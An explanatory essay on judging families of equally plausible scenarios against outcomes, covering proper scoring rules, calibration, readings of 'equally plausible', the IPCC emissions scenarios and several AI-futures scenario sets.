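# How to evaluate a family of equally plausible scenarios as a whole

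## Why the members of a scenario family cannot be tested one by one

A scenario is a description, in words or numbers, of a future course of events that its issuer says could happen. Governments, climate bodies, energy agencies and people who study artificial intelligence usually publish several scenarios together, all made by the same method, and often decline to say which they believe. Such a set is called a scenario family, and each scenario in it is a member. Evaluating a family means comparing it with the outcome, which is what actually happened, and judging from the comparison how much the family was worth. Checking the members against the outcome one at a time doesn't work, as a small invented case shows.

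Suppose that in 2015 a research institute publishes four paths for how much electricity a country's data centres will use each year, in terawatt-hours (TWh). The institute prefers none of the four. In 2025 the data centres use 34 TWh.

| | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 15 | 17 | 20 |
| Path B | 15 | 20 | 30 |
| Path C | 15 | 24 | 40 |
| Path D | 15 | 28 | 50 |
| Outcome | 15 | 23 | 34 |

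In 2025 path B misses by 4 TWh, C by 6, A by 14 and D by 16. If a hit is anything closer than 5 TWh, only B hits. No outcome could have produced two hits, because neighbouring paths end 10 TWh apart and a single number cannot be less than 5 from both. In any family whose members all differ from one another by at least 2t, at most one can be less than t from the outcome, so the rest must miss.

Now suppose that the country's future really is a fair draw among these four paths, so that use in 2025 is equally likely to be 20, 30, 40 or 50 TWh, and that the institute knows this. Nobody could write a better family of scenarios, yet three of its four members are certain to turn out wrong. A critic who counts misses would report a failure rate of 75 per cent, even though the family contains everything that could be known in advance.

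### Scenarios, projections and forecasts

Much of the trouble comes from reading a scenario as a forecast. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, distinguishes the two. Its data centre's glossary, *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, uses "projection" for any description of the future and the path to it, and more narrowly for a model's estimate of future climate. A projection becomes a forecast when somebody labels it the most likely one. A scenario has to be coherent, consistent and plausible, but it has no such label. The IPCC (2007) describes scenarios as alternative images of the future without ascribed likelihoods, and according to OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, each one may have a low probability of occurring. A member's low probability is therefore not a defect.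 Each path has a 25 per cent chance in a family of four equally likely paths, and 2.5 per cent in a family of forty.

The IPCC uses the term "scenario family" only for scenarios that share one storyline about population, politics, the economy and technology. Evaluating a set requires a broader definition, in which a family is all the scenarios that an issuer publishes together and makes by one construction process. That process might be sampling from a model, varying one parameter, or combining assumptions and keeping some of the combinations.

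What does the issuer of such a family commit itself to? According to the IPCC glossary, a set of scenarios often serves to reflect, as well as possible, the range of uncertainty in projections. That is a real commitment and it can fail, but it concerns the set. Weather services are in the same position. ECMWF's *Medium Range Forecasting*, a user guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, describes an ensemble, which is a family of computer forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. It has one unperturbed run and 50 perturbed ones. The guide treats them all as equally valid, and it warns that a member on its own gives no estimate of uncertainty. (Whether "equally" means the same thing for a weather run as for an emissions scenario is a separate problem.)

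### How to score a probability

Forecasters who state probabilities face a milder version of this difficulty, and statisticians have a good answer to it. Suppose a forecaster is asked whether use in the invented country will exceed 25 TWh in 2025. If the future is equally likely to follow any of the four paths, the right probability is 0.75, because three of the four end above 25 TWh.

The Brier score for one such forecast is (x − y)², where x is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over many forecasts. Suppose the true chance that use passes 25 TWh is 0.75. A forecaster who says 0.75 scores 0.0625 if it does and 0.5625 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.1875. One who says 1 scores 0 three times in four and 1, the worst possible score, the fourth time, for an average of 0.25. Saying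 0.5 also gives 0.25. In general, the expected score is (x − p)² + p(1 − p), where p is the true chance, and this is smallest when x equals p. Statisticians call this a proper scoring rule because forecasters do best, in expectation, by reporting what they believe.

Each path can also be scored as if it were a forecast. Paths B, C and D each amount to a flat yes, with an expected score of 0.25, and path A amounts to a flat no, with an expected score of 0.75. The average is therefore 0.375, exactly twice the expected penalty of a forecaster who just reports the share of members above 25 TWh. Both cases use the same information and differ only in whether the paths are scored individually or as a family.

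Probability forecasts are also judged by their calibration and sharpness. Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so about three quarters of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 75 per cent will happen. A forecast that gives a whole distribution is calibrated if nobody can tell the observation from a random draw from that distribution (Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, *Verification*, 2017). Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast is. It depends on the forecast alone, so it can be measured before the outcome is known (*Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, 2022). A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day may be perfectly calibrated but of little use. The accepted aim is to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

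Calibration can only be measured over many forecasts, whereas sharpness can be measured from one. *Forecast verification*, a website maintained by meteorologists, notes that a single probability forecast is generally difficult to verify. If a forecaster gives a 0.75 probability that use will exceed 25 TWh and it stays below that level, this outcome alone does not show that the forecast was wrong.

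### Why averaging and ranking misleads

Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen set out the usual advice for comparing forecasting methods, which is to score every forecast with a proper score, average the scores over a test set and prefer the method with the lowest mean. This is sound advice for methods that compete to answer the same question, but the members of a scenario family don't compete with each other, and ranking them produces some odd results.

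Take the outcome of 34 TWh again. The squared errors of the four paths are 196, 16, 36 and 256, and their average is 126. A fifth path through the mean of the four, 35 TWh, has a squared error of 1. The gap of 125 is exactly the variance of the members around their mean, and this is an identity that holds for any set of numbers and any outcome:

average squared error of the members = squared error of their mean + variance of the members.

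The mean therefore scores better than the members do on average, whatever the data show, and its advantage grows with the spread of the family. An issuer that honestly shows more uncertainty gets a worse average score for its members. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives a related warning that averaging climate models' estimates of past climate change can improve on the models' average accuracy, but that the improvement may follow from algebra and be no evidence of skill. In the version of the example where the future is a fair draw among the four paths, the best-scoring value, 35 TWh, can never occur.

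Something similar happens with real data. In *RainFlow*, Meignin, Mallet and Viltard (2026) estimated rain over France from infrared satellite images, which show the tops of clouds but leave much of the rain underneath uncertain. Their model generated fifty possible rain fields for each image. They compared these with the output of a network that returns one smooth best estimate, using radar as the truth, over 1,349 scenes from 2019. Individually, the generated fields were less accurate, with a typical error (root mean square) of 1.98 millimetres an hour, against 1.48 for the smooth estimate.

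Yet the smooth estimate looked much less like rain. It showed rain over 42 per cent of the area, compared with 29 per cent on the radar and about 26 per cent in a typical member. Its heaviest rain was near 100 millimetres an hour, while the heaviest in both the observations and the members was about 300. Meignin and colleagues regard the members' larger error as expected, because each member is a draw from a distribution rather than its average. When they scored the fifty fields together using the CRPS, a proper score for whole distributions, the set did better than the single estimate, with 0.275 against 0.408 (lower is better). RainFlow estimates rain that is already falling, so these results are not evidence about forecasting, but the same arithmetic applies to forecasts.

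Meteorologists have long known that an average can hide a feature shared by every forecast in an ensemble. In ECMWF's experience, the ensemble mean is generally more accurate than the unperturbed run beyond the short range, but it is not a physically consistent state of the atmosphere. ECMWF's *Basic ensemble Products* describes an ensemble in which every member has a deep low with gales, each in a different place. The mean shows a shallow depression and weak winds. A reader who picked the path with the lowest expected squared error would miss the gale that occurs in every member.

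Ranking fails for a deeper reason too, which is that nobody asked the issuer for a best guess. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated three people who forecast a volatile asset price 100,000 times. The statistician knew the process that generated the prices and always gave the true mean, while the optimist always said 5 and the pessimist always said 0.05. The statistician won easily on squared error but lost to the pessimist on absolute error (0.97 to 0.96) and to the optimist on relative error (0.97 to 0.87). Gneiting concludes that a single number can be scored sensibly only if the forecaster knew the score beforehand or was told to report a particular feature of the distribution, such as its mean or median. The institute drew path D of the invented family to show that use might reach 50 TWh, not to report a mean or median, so the path's distance from 34 does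 not show whether use might have reached 50.

### Credit for the closest member

Once the outcome is known, some member will always be closest to it, so being closest does not show that a member was right. The issuer can also shrink the distance to the closest member by spacing the paths more tightly. If the paths end at 20, 30, 40 and 50 TWh, every outcome between 15 and 55 TWh lies within 5 TWh of one of them. If they are 1 TWh apart, every outcome in the range lies within 0.5 TWh of one. The institute could then point to a near-perfect match while knowing no more about data centres than before.

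The closest member can also change over time. In the table, path C is closest in 2020, off by only 1 TWh, but path B is closest in 2025. Anyone who said in 2020 that the country was "on path C" would have expected 40 TWh.

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) used a computer model called World3 to generate scenarios for population, industry, food and pollution, some of which ended in collapse. Earlier comparisons with data found that the world was following one of the collapse scenarios, "business as usual". Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021) describes a new comparison with four scenarios, in which business as usual was no longer one of the two closest fits. Of the two that fitted best, one assumes twice the natural resources and ends in a collapse from pollution, and the other assumes unprecedented technological innovation and ends in a moderate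 decline. The comparison could not distinguish between these two, because for several variables the scenarios diverge significantly only after 2020. *Update to limits to growth* (2021), the journal article on the comparison, also reports that absolute differences were often not yet large, even for the scenario that fitted worst.

The essay treats the close fit of all four scenarios as evidence that World3 is accurate. This does judge the family as a whole, but the judgement is weak, because when the scenarios have barely diverged, a good fit to all of them shows little more than that existing trends continued. The new comparison also used the 2004 version of the model, while the earlier ones used the 1972 version, so some of the change in the ranking may come from differences between the versions rather than from changes in the world.

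People blame single scenarios as easily as they credit them. RCP8.5 is a scenario of very high greenhouse gas emissions that climate modellers used for years. *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) reported that it matched historical cumulative emissions to within 1 per cent and was the best match out to mid-century under current and stated policies. (A cumulative total can match even when its fossil-fuel and land-use emissions err in opposite directions.) Six years later, researchers retired the scenario as implausible, partly because of trends in the cost of renewable energy. The president of the United States then announced that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong, as Hausfather, Peters and Forster recount in *On the death of RCP8.5* (2026). But the IPCC's position was that scenarios are not forecasts. The 2020 paper's claim about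 mid-century is harder to defend that way, because it does come close to a forecast.

A reader can still fault a single member for bad arithmetic or for contradicting facts known on the day of publication. If the issuer names a favourite in advance, that member becomes a forecast, and anyone can score it as one.

### What one can ask of the set

If no member can fail alone, an issuer might seem to be safe whatever happens. It isn't, because the family as a whole can fail. Three questions bring this out:

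- Did the family include what happened?
- Was it narrower than an easy alternative?
- Did its spread match the real uncertainty?

The invented family passes on inclusion, since 34 lies between 20 and 50. But its width matters too, because a family that ran from 0 to 1,000 TWh would also have passed. *Forecast verification* defines skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast, usually an unskilled one such as "no change", and a family needs a reference of the same kind. Suppose that data-centre use in comparable countries had grown over earlier decades by anything from nothing to 250 per cent. Anyone with that record could quickly have written down a range of 15 to 52.5 TWh. That range is 37.5 TWh wide and the institute's is 30, so the institute's work narrowed it by a fifth. If the institute's range had been wider than this simple reference, it would deserve no credit for including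 34.

It is harder to tell whether the spread was right, because that is a question of calibration. An outcome of 34 fits a well-judged range of 20 to 50, but it fits a range that was far too wide just as well. Repeated cases help. Across their 1,349 scenes, Meignin and colleagues compared the spread of the fifty fields with the error of their mean and found the spread about 11 per cent too small. The shortfall was at the high end, where the observed rain exceeded all fifty members somewhat more often than it should have. There was no such excess at the low end.

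## What "equally plausible" can mean

Whether a family's spread matches the real uncertainty depends on what its issuer claimed about the members, and issuers are often vague about that. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES). It called them all "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence" and the six groups they fell into "equally sound". A reader can interpret such a statement in at least four ways, with different consequences even for a family as simple as the four invented paths for data-centre electricity, which end at 20, 30, 40 and 50 TWh.

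| Reading | What the institute means | Chance that 2025 use lies between 20 and 50 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability | Each path is as likely to come true as any other | Not fixed, but 100% if no other path is possible |
| Exchangeability | The paths and the outcome are like five draws from one hat | 60% |
| Equal regions | Each path stands for a region of futures, and the regions are equally likely | Between 50% and 100% |
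| Non-exclusion | Nobody can rule out any of the paths | Not stated |

Suppose that use in 2025 had come to 60 TWh instead of 34. If the institute had meant that the four paths were equally probable and the only ones possible, this would refute its claim. If it had meant exchangeability, 60 TWh would be unremarkable, because the outcome has one chance in five of landing above every path. On the equal-regions reading, the outcome would fall in path D's region, and on the non-exclusion reading it would have no bearing on the claim.

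### Why an exact path has almost no probability

The equal-probability reading is the most literal, but the chance of following any exact path is practically zero. If every value between 15 and 55 TWh is equally likely, the chance of landing within 0.5 TWh of 40 is 2.5 per cent. Within 0.05 TWh it is 0.25 per cent, and it approaches zero as the margin shrinks. A ten-year path is even harder to match. If use has an even chance each year of staying close to the path, given that it has stayed close so far, the chance that it stays close for all ten years is 1 in 1,024.

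The same thing happens with scenarios written in words. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five stories about artificial intelligence, written to help policymakers test their plans. In one of them, "Slow Burn", AI progress slows after 2028, a market correction reduces growth for a while, many start-ups collapse and populist parties campaign against AI. If each of these four details had an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 41 per cent. For ten such details it would be 11 per cent, and the full story has many more than ten.

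So all exact paths are equally probable in the trivial sense that each has a probability of about zero. To claim anything more, an issuer has to state a margin, and its units matter. A margin of 1 TWh either way gives each invented path a band 2 TWh wide. A margin of 5 per cent gives path A a band from 19 to 21 TWh and path D one from 47.5 to 52.5 TWh. If all levels of use in the range are equally likely, the two paths are equally probable with the first margin, but path D is two and a half times as probable as path A with the second.

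Once the claim that the paths are equally probable includes a margin around each path, it can be tested against outcomes from many families by the same institute. A single outcome near path B wouldn't count against the claim, since any outcome must fall either within some path's margin or outside them all. But if outcomes across many families land near the highest path three times as often as near the lowest, the paths are not equally probable.

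### Draws from a hat and regions of futures

Exchangeability means that relabelling the members and the outcome in any order would not change their joint probability. It is as if five slips of paper were drawn from a hat, with the first four becoming the paths and the fifth becoming the outcome. The outcome is then equally likely to have any rank among the five, from lowest to highest. It falls below all four paths one time in five and above all four one time in five, so it falls within their range three times in five. With n members, the probability that it falls within the range is (n − 1)/(n + 1), or 96 per cent for the 50 perturbed runs of a weather ensemble. Exchangeability is roughly what weather forecasters have in mind when they treat their runs as equally valid.

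Equally plausible scenarios can have values that are not equally probable. If most slips in the hat carry numbers near the middle and one draw turns out far from the rest, the outcome is less likely to land near that draw than near the others. The draws have equal chances of being closest to the outcome only before anyone looks at their numbers.

It would count against exchangeability if outcomes fell outside the range of four paths much more often than two times in five, or almost never. Sometimes the scenarios themselves are evidence against it before any outcome arrives. Random draws rarely come out as evenly spaced as 20, 30, 40 and 50. In SRES, 26 of the 40 scenarios match their storyline's population to within 5 per cent and its economic growth to within 10 per cent, and the IPCC warns that they are not independent of each other. Exchangeable scenarios can be dependent, but this kind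 of clustering rules out exchangeability because scenarios in the same cluster resemble each other more closely than anybody could expect the real world to resemble any of them.

On the equal-regions reading, each path represents the futures nearest to it. For the invented family, the boundaries might be 25, 35 and 45 TWh, with a 25 per cent chance for each of the four regions. The two middle regions lie entirely within 20 to 50 TWh, so that range has at least a 50 per cent chance of covering the outcome. Every outcome falls into exactly one region, so this reading turns the family into an ordinary probability forecast. Like any such forecast, it can fail only over many families, if outcomes fall in some regions much more often than in others.

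However, the issuer has to draw the boundaries so that no future belongs to two regions. The Government Office for Science describes its five scenarios as not mutually exclusive, because the real future will include elements of each and could move from one to another. Giving each scenario a probability of 1/5 therefore wouldn't necessarily describe a complete set of alternatives. Anyone using this reading must first sort the futures into classes that don't overlap, for example by the level of AI capability in 2030 alone.

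### Claiming only that nobody can rule a member out

The non-exclusion reading is the weakest. No outcome, including 34 TWh, would show that the institute could have ruled out 50 TWh in 2015. Only evidence that a scenario was already impossible, or nearly so, on the day of publication counts against this reading.

Schenk and Lensink (2007), in *Communicating uncertainty in the IPCC's greenhouse gas emissions scenarios*, looked for such evidence in SRES. Income per person in Japan grew by as much as 8 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973, but over periods of half a century growth has not exceeded 3 per cent a year. Several SRES scenarios include growth above 3 per cent for a hundred years. At exactly 3 per cent, income multiplies by 4.4 in fifty years and by 19 in a hundred. Schenk and Lensink judge such growth implausible in the light of history, but they do not call it impossible in every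 sense, because "without restrictions everything is possible". A claim of non-exclusion therefore also needs a standard, such as a chance of at least 1 in 100, before evidence can settle whether a member belongs in the set.

The right standard may also differ between readers. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a review by the US Climate Change Science Program, considers people who plan for the effects of climate change. They may reasonably leave out scenarios with the very highest emissions, because visible damage would probably push governments to cut emissions. An official deciding whether to make those cuts can't leave out those scenarios, because a conclusion that cuts are unnecessary would otherwise rest on the assumption that governments will make them.

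If "plausible" means that nobody can rule a scenario out, "equally" adds nothing, because this kind of plausibility has no degrees. Scenarios that nobody can rule out may still differ in probability by a factor of a hundred.

### Equal weights depend on the grouping

Suppose a reader gives the scenarios in a family equal weights anyway. The Government Office for Science sorts its five scenarios into three technological trajectories. AI progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and accelerates rapidly in Take-Off. Take-Off gets 1/5 if the five scenarios are weighted equally, but 1/3 if the three trajectories are, which leaves 1/6 for each of the other scenarios.

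This changes the answers to practical questions, such as how likely AI is to displace workers on a wide scale. That happens in both Transformation Economy and Take-Off, so its probability is 2/5 if each scenario gets equal weight and 1/2 if each trajectory does. The office puts estimates of likelihood outside the scope of its work, so either weighting is the reader's own assumption.

SRES offers even more choice. Its scenarios follow four storylines. A1 is a world of rapid growth and new technology, A2 a divided world with a growing population, B1 a world moving towards services and clean technology, and B2 a world of local solutions. The IPCC lists 17 scenarios under A1 and far fewer under each of the others.

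| Storyline | Scenarios | Weight by scenario | Weight by storyline | Weight by six groups | Weight by seven groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 17 | 42.5% | 25% | 50% | 57% |
| A2 | 6 | 15% | 25% | 17% | 14% |
| B1 | 9 | 22.5% | 25% | 17% | 14% |
| B2 | 8 | 20% | 25% | 17% | 14% |

Even the deadline affects these numbers. Three scenarios, two of them in A1, arrived after the cut-off date in July 1999. Excluding all three lowers A1's weight by scenario to 15 out of 37, or 41 per cent.

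The last two columns differ because the IPCC counted the groups in two ways. Its technical summary separates coal from oil and gas within A1, which makes seven groups, while its summary for policymakers merges them, which makes six. Both summaries call their groups equally sound. If "equally sound" meant "equally probable", the fossil-intensive futures in A1 would have a probability of 2/7 in the first summary and 1/6 in the second. The same futures can't have two different probabilities, so "equally sound" can't have meant "equally probable".

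Equal weights rest on the principle of indifference, under which someone with no reason to think one possibility more likely than another should give them the same probability. Critics object that the result depends on how the possibilities are listed, and that ignorance is no basis for choosing a list. The same problem arises with a continuous quantity. Suppose a forecaster knows only that data-centre use was 15 TWh in 2015 and will be between 15 and 60 TWh in 2025. If she treats every amount in that range as equally likely, the chance that use exceeds 30 TWh is 2/3. But the range can also be described as zero to two doublings of the 2015 level, with 30 TWh at one doubling. If she treats every number of doublings in that range, including fractions, as equally likely, the chance is 1/2.

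John Maynard Keynes, who named the principle of indifference, wanted to restrict it to possibilities that can't be split into further ones of the same kind. Scenarios don't meet that condition, because a writer can always split one into two.

Equal weights are better justified when they come from how the family was constructed. If a computer draws members at random from a model, each draw deserves the same weight, and that weight doesn't rest on ignorance. But the resulting probabilities describe the model and may not fit the world. Stainforth (2007) sees no need to believe that even the most comprehensive climate models yield probabilities relevant to decisions.

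If the members are not random draws, an evaluator can still try weighting them equally, but should choose how to group them before learning the outcome and report the result under at least one other grouping. A verdict on the family that changes with the grouping deserves little confidence.

### The dispute over the IPCC's scenarios

The IPCC tried to stop readers from inferring probabilities from SRES. It denied that any scenario was a best guess and advised against constructing one. It also warned that a scenario's position among the 40 does not indicate how likely it is. It chose a "marker" scenario to illustrate each storyline, and described the markers as "first among equals" but no more likely than the other scenarios.

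That leaves non-exclusion as the closest reading, but the SRES team's wording was inconsistent. Schenk and Lensink point out that the team also called the scenarios "plausible" and "equally possible", and wrote that it had treated none as more or less "probable" than others in the same storyline. Taken literally, this last statement allows one storyline to be more likely than another. Some members of the team described B2 elsewhere as "dynamics as usual", which suggests they thought it the most likely.

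The climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued for assigning probabilities in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), and said that the fight against global warming has to begin with an assessment of how likely it is. Pittock, Jones and Mitchell (2001) also argued for probabilities in *Probabilities will help us plan for climate change*. The IPCC gave the main argument in its 2007 assessment, which is that if experts don't assign probabilities, decision-makers will inevitably do it themselves, without the techniques experts use to control well-known biases.

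This argument has some force. Suppose that, in the invented paths, new power lines would cost 10 million pounds and prevent a loss of 100 million if use reached 50 TWh. A planner who cares only about expected costs and decides not to build them is acting as if the chance of reaching 50 TWh were below 10 per cent, even if he has never estimated it.

Two members of the SRES team, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), took the opposite view. *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* argued that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely. One difficulty with assigning probabilities is that the driving forces depend on each other. For example, zero economic growth doesn't go together with rapid technological change, so separate probabilities for each force would produce combinations that make no sense. This seems to me a reason to assign probabilities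 to combinations of forces rather than to assign none.

In SRES itself, the IPCC gave a stronger reason for not assigning probabilities. It said that nobody can quantify, even in principle, the uncertainty from what modellers leave out for lack of knowledge. But the range of a family of scenarios has the same problem as a probability distribution, since it leaves out the same things.

Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues proposed a way to avoid the dispute in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004). They describe climate change as a case of deep uncertainty, in which decision-makers don't know or can't agree on the right model, the probabilities of its inputs or the values to rank the results by. Experts' probabilities may then describe the world poorly, and decision-makers will tend to believe the ones that suit their priorities.

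The usual approach, which Lempert and colleagues call "predict-then-act", starts with probabilities and derives the best policy from them. Their alternative, "assess-risk-of-policy", starts with the policies. Both might use the same model and run it thousands of times with different inputs. An analyst using the first approach would report the distribution of, say, global temperature in 2100. With the second, the analyst would sort the runs by whether a policy does well or badly and look for what the bad ones have in common. The analyst would then work out how likely the bad cases would have to be for another policy to become the better choice. In the power line example this threshold is 10 per cent, so the planner only has to decide whether the chance of 50 TWh is above or below that.

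This approach still uses probabilities, but fewer of them, and they come at the end. Lempert and colleagues admit that it also depends on subjective judgements, such as which models and policies to include, and that predict-then-act is probably more useful where science can rigorously define the boundaries of the problem. A family used in their way can still fail if a policy that performed well in every scenario performs badly in the real world.

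### What people mean by "plausible"

Scenario planners often choose the word "plausible" because they believe it stretches people's thinking beyond what they consider probable. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues tested this in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025). They recruited 264 graduates online and showed each of them two diagrams of causes, one for COVID-19 deaths in England and one for house prices in the United Kingdom. One diagram was simple and the other complex. Participants saw the figures for August 2021 (2,989 deaths in the month and a median price of £264,244), then gave a high and a low value for deaths six months later and for prices twelve months later. Depending on their group, they were asked for "surprising", "plausible" or "probable" values.

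The main measure was the gap between the high and the low value. These are its means, averaged over the simple and complex diagrams:

| Word in the instructions | COVID-19 deaths | House prices |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | 5,100 | £76,000 |
| Plausible | 7,400 | £91,000 |
| Surprising | 25,000 | £193,000 |

"Surprising" produced significantly wider gaps than the other two words on both topics, while the complexity of the diagram had no significant effect. Derbyshire and colleagues conclude that the values under "plausible" and "probable" did not differ significantly. That is true for deaths (p = 0.102) and for the high values on both topics, but for house prices the gap was wider under "plausible" (p = 0.039). The effect was small, and the p-value is one-tailed; a two-tailed test would give about 0.08.

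The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two words mean the same thing. The sample was only large enough to detect a medium-sized effect reliably, and on both topics the difference ran in the direction scenario planners would expect. In a questionnaire at the end, people in the "plausible" group also distinguished between an outcome that is likely and one that follows from a compelling story. They seem to have understood the difference but given similar numbers anyway. Participants were not experts, and they worked alone for about 20 minutes, whereas a real scenario exercise can take a group several days.

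If professional scenario writers behave the same way, the range they call plausible is not much wider than the one they would call probable, and outcomes will fall outside it more often than readers expect. The experiment also bears on the non-exclusion reading. People thinking about surprises gave values far beyond those that others called plausible, so in practice "plausible" seems to exclude a good deal.

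### The objection that scenarios are not forecasts

Issuers usually tell people who want to score their scenarios that scenarios are not forecasts. The Government Office for Science calls its scenarios "tools to explore different futures", meant for testing how a policy would perform in each. A ministry that checks its plans against the Take-Off scenario may be better prepared for a crisis even if AI progress slows.

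The objection is right about single scenarios, and about an evaluator who assigns a probability of 1/5 to each of five scenarios after the issuer declined to give any, because the score then depends partly on the evaluator's own weights. But the family can still be tested in other ways. If calling some futures plausible excludes others, and one of the excluded futures happens, that counts against the issuer. If it excludes nothing, the institute could just as well have published paths ending at 2 and 2,000 TWh, and readers learn nothing from the paths it chose.

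An issuer might reply that the members are examples of plausible futures and were not meant to mark the limits. The Government Office for Science says its scenarios are not exhaustive. This is a good answer when the outcome falls between two members, but it is less convincing when the outcome falls beyond all of them, because readers who want to know how far things could go will look at the extremes.

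Issuers also tend to commit to more than the objection suggests. The IPCC wrote that its four storylines together cover "a significant portion" of the uncertainty in the main driving forces. That claim is vague, but population or economic growth far outside the range of all 40 scenarios would count against it. The Government Office for Science goes further by scoring each scenario from 1 to 5 on scales such as capability and adoption, where the ends of each scale mark the bounds of what it considers plausible for 2030. Even a 1 for capability means AI systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026. If AI hardly improves by 2030, the whole family will have been wrong, even though no scenario in it was a forecast.

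## How a family is constructed and what that makes testable

Issuers seldom explain what they mean by "plausible", but most describe how they made their scenarios, which limits what they could have meant. The three main methods are drawing scenarios at random from a model, varying one assumption, and combining several assumptions and keeping some of the combinations. Only random drawing can support interpreting "plausible" as exchangeability, which treats the actual outcome as one more draw from the same source as the scenarios.

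### Drawing members from a model

*AI Futures Model* (2025), by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, estimates when AI will be able to do all of an AI company's coding. It starts from the trend in AI systems' time horizons on coding tasks, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The model extends this trend and adjusts it for factors such as slower growth in computing power or faster research with AI's help. Nobody knows the right values for these adjustments, so the group runs the model repeatedly with different settings (a Monte Carlo simulation). Each run produces one path of AI progress, with its own date for the full automation of coding.

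The runs are exchangeable with one another because they all come from the same procedure and their order means nothing. The real future is exchangeable with them only if the model and the spread of its settings are right, which the group doesn't claim. It says that data support only some of the settings and the rest are intuitive guesses, so its forecasters adjust the output by hand. Eli Lifland moved his median date from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and training data might run short. He also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He therefore expects the real date to fall late among the runs more often than exchangeability implies. An evaluator can test either the raw runs or the adjusted forecast, but has to choose in advance.

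*Dynamical models of AI governability*, by the AI research group EleutherAI, contains another sampled family, labelled "Plausible futures". The paper models the work that builds future AI as two competing pools, one cooperative and one uncooperative, and draws the uncertain rates of growth and leakage at random. Its chart shows a band containing 85 per cent of the runs. This gives "plausible" a fairly exact meaning, since an outcome should fall outside the band about 15 per cent of the time if the model is right. Testing this would require measuring how much AI development is uncooperative, and there is no obvious public source for that.

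### Varying one assumption

The OECD's four trajectories for AI differ in how fast AI progresses. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), a study for European decision-makers, takes the same approach with three projections for the next 36 months, called Plateau, Continued Pace and Accelerated Pace.

In a family like this, someone chooses the settings, usually a low one, a high one and something in between. The members then fall in the same order on every quantity that rises with the assumption, and the gaps between them depend on the settings chosen. There is no reason to expect the outcome to be equally likely to land in each gap, so the construction doesn't support exchangeability. The equal-regions reading fits better, because an issuer can easily divide a single scale into ranges that don't overlap.

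The appliedAI Institute divides the possible outcomes into regions of unequal probability. It gives Plateau 5 per cent, Continued Pace 50 per cent and Accelerated Pace 45 per cent, and calls the three "mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive", so exactly one should come true. This is a probability forecast that anyone can score, provided they can tell which projection came true. The institute says that one of them "will most closely describe what actually happens", but this would be true of any three projections.

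Its thresholds on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) are more useful but also have problems. On SWE-bench, a test of real software problems, scores approach 90 per cent under Continued Pace and exceed 95 per cent under Accelerated Pace, so a score of 93 per cent would fit neither scenario. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, scores stagnate below 50 per cent under Plateau, but the institute also reports that an AI system has already scored 84.6 per cent. Applied strictly, that threshold would rule out Plateau from the start, yet the institute still gave the scenario a 5 per cent chance when it last reviewed the study in August 2026.

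### Combining assumptions and keeping some combinations

The Government Office for Science used the third process for its first set of AI scenarios, in 2023. It picked five uncertain factors, such as AI capability and geopolitics, and gave each two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which makes 32 combinations. The office then checked each outcome against every other and discarded the combinations that were implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative.

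Choosing scenarios for diversity is sensible when they will be used to test policies, but it destroys any exchangeability they had. If the 13 candidates had been random draws, which they weren't, their values for a single number such as unemployment in 2030 would leave 14 gaps, counting the two ends, and the outcome would be equally likely to fall into each.

| Which five of the 13 the experts keep | Chance that the outcome falls within their range |
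|---|---|
| Five at random | 4/6, or 67% |
| The highest, the lowest and any three others | 12/14, or 86% |
| The five in the middle | 4/14, or 29% |

The same candidates can give a range that usually contains the outcome or one that usually misses it, and the vote decides which.

The Government Office for Science also left out some futures on purpose. Its report on this first set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), includes no largely benign scenario. In all five scenarios, the UK government does nothing to steer AI, because policymakers need an unsolved problem to test their ideas on. But the office calls it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. It therefore expected the real future to differ from all five scenarios in a known way, so that future can't be treated as a sixth draw.

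For the 2026 set, the office split one factor in two, making six, and scored each from 1 to 5. This allows 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations, of which the family contains five. The office rewrote all the scenarios and added one with new themes, Augmented Growth, to balance risks and opportunities. In the new scenarios, the office generally assumes that more capable AI will be more widely used, though it admits that high capability could coexist with low adoption. Such an outcome might resemble none of the family's scenarios, even if it fell within their range on both capability and adoption.

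The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, started with 25 factors and reduced them to nine. Each is a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times as fast, so there are 2⁹, or 512, possible combinations. The Centre discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines. It describes four exclusions, which would leave 210 combinations if applied strictly.

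One of the four is about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Centre left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. (The pair of values it lists for this exclusion is powerful open-weight models with inadequate guardrails, which is the opposite case and presumably a slip.) So the family leaves out a future that the Centre may well have thought more likely than some it kept.

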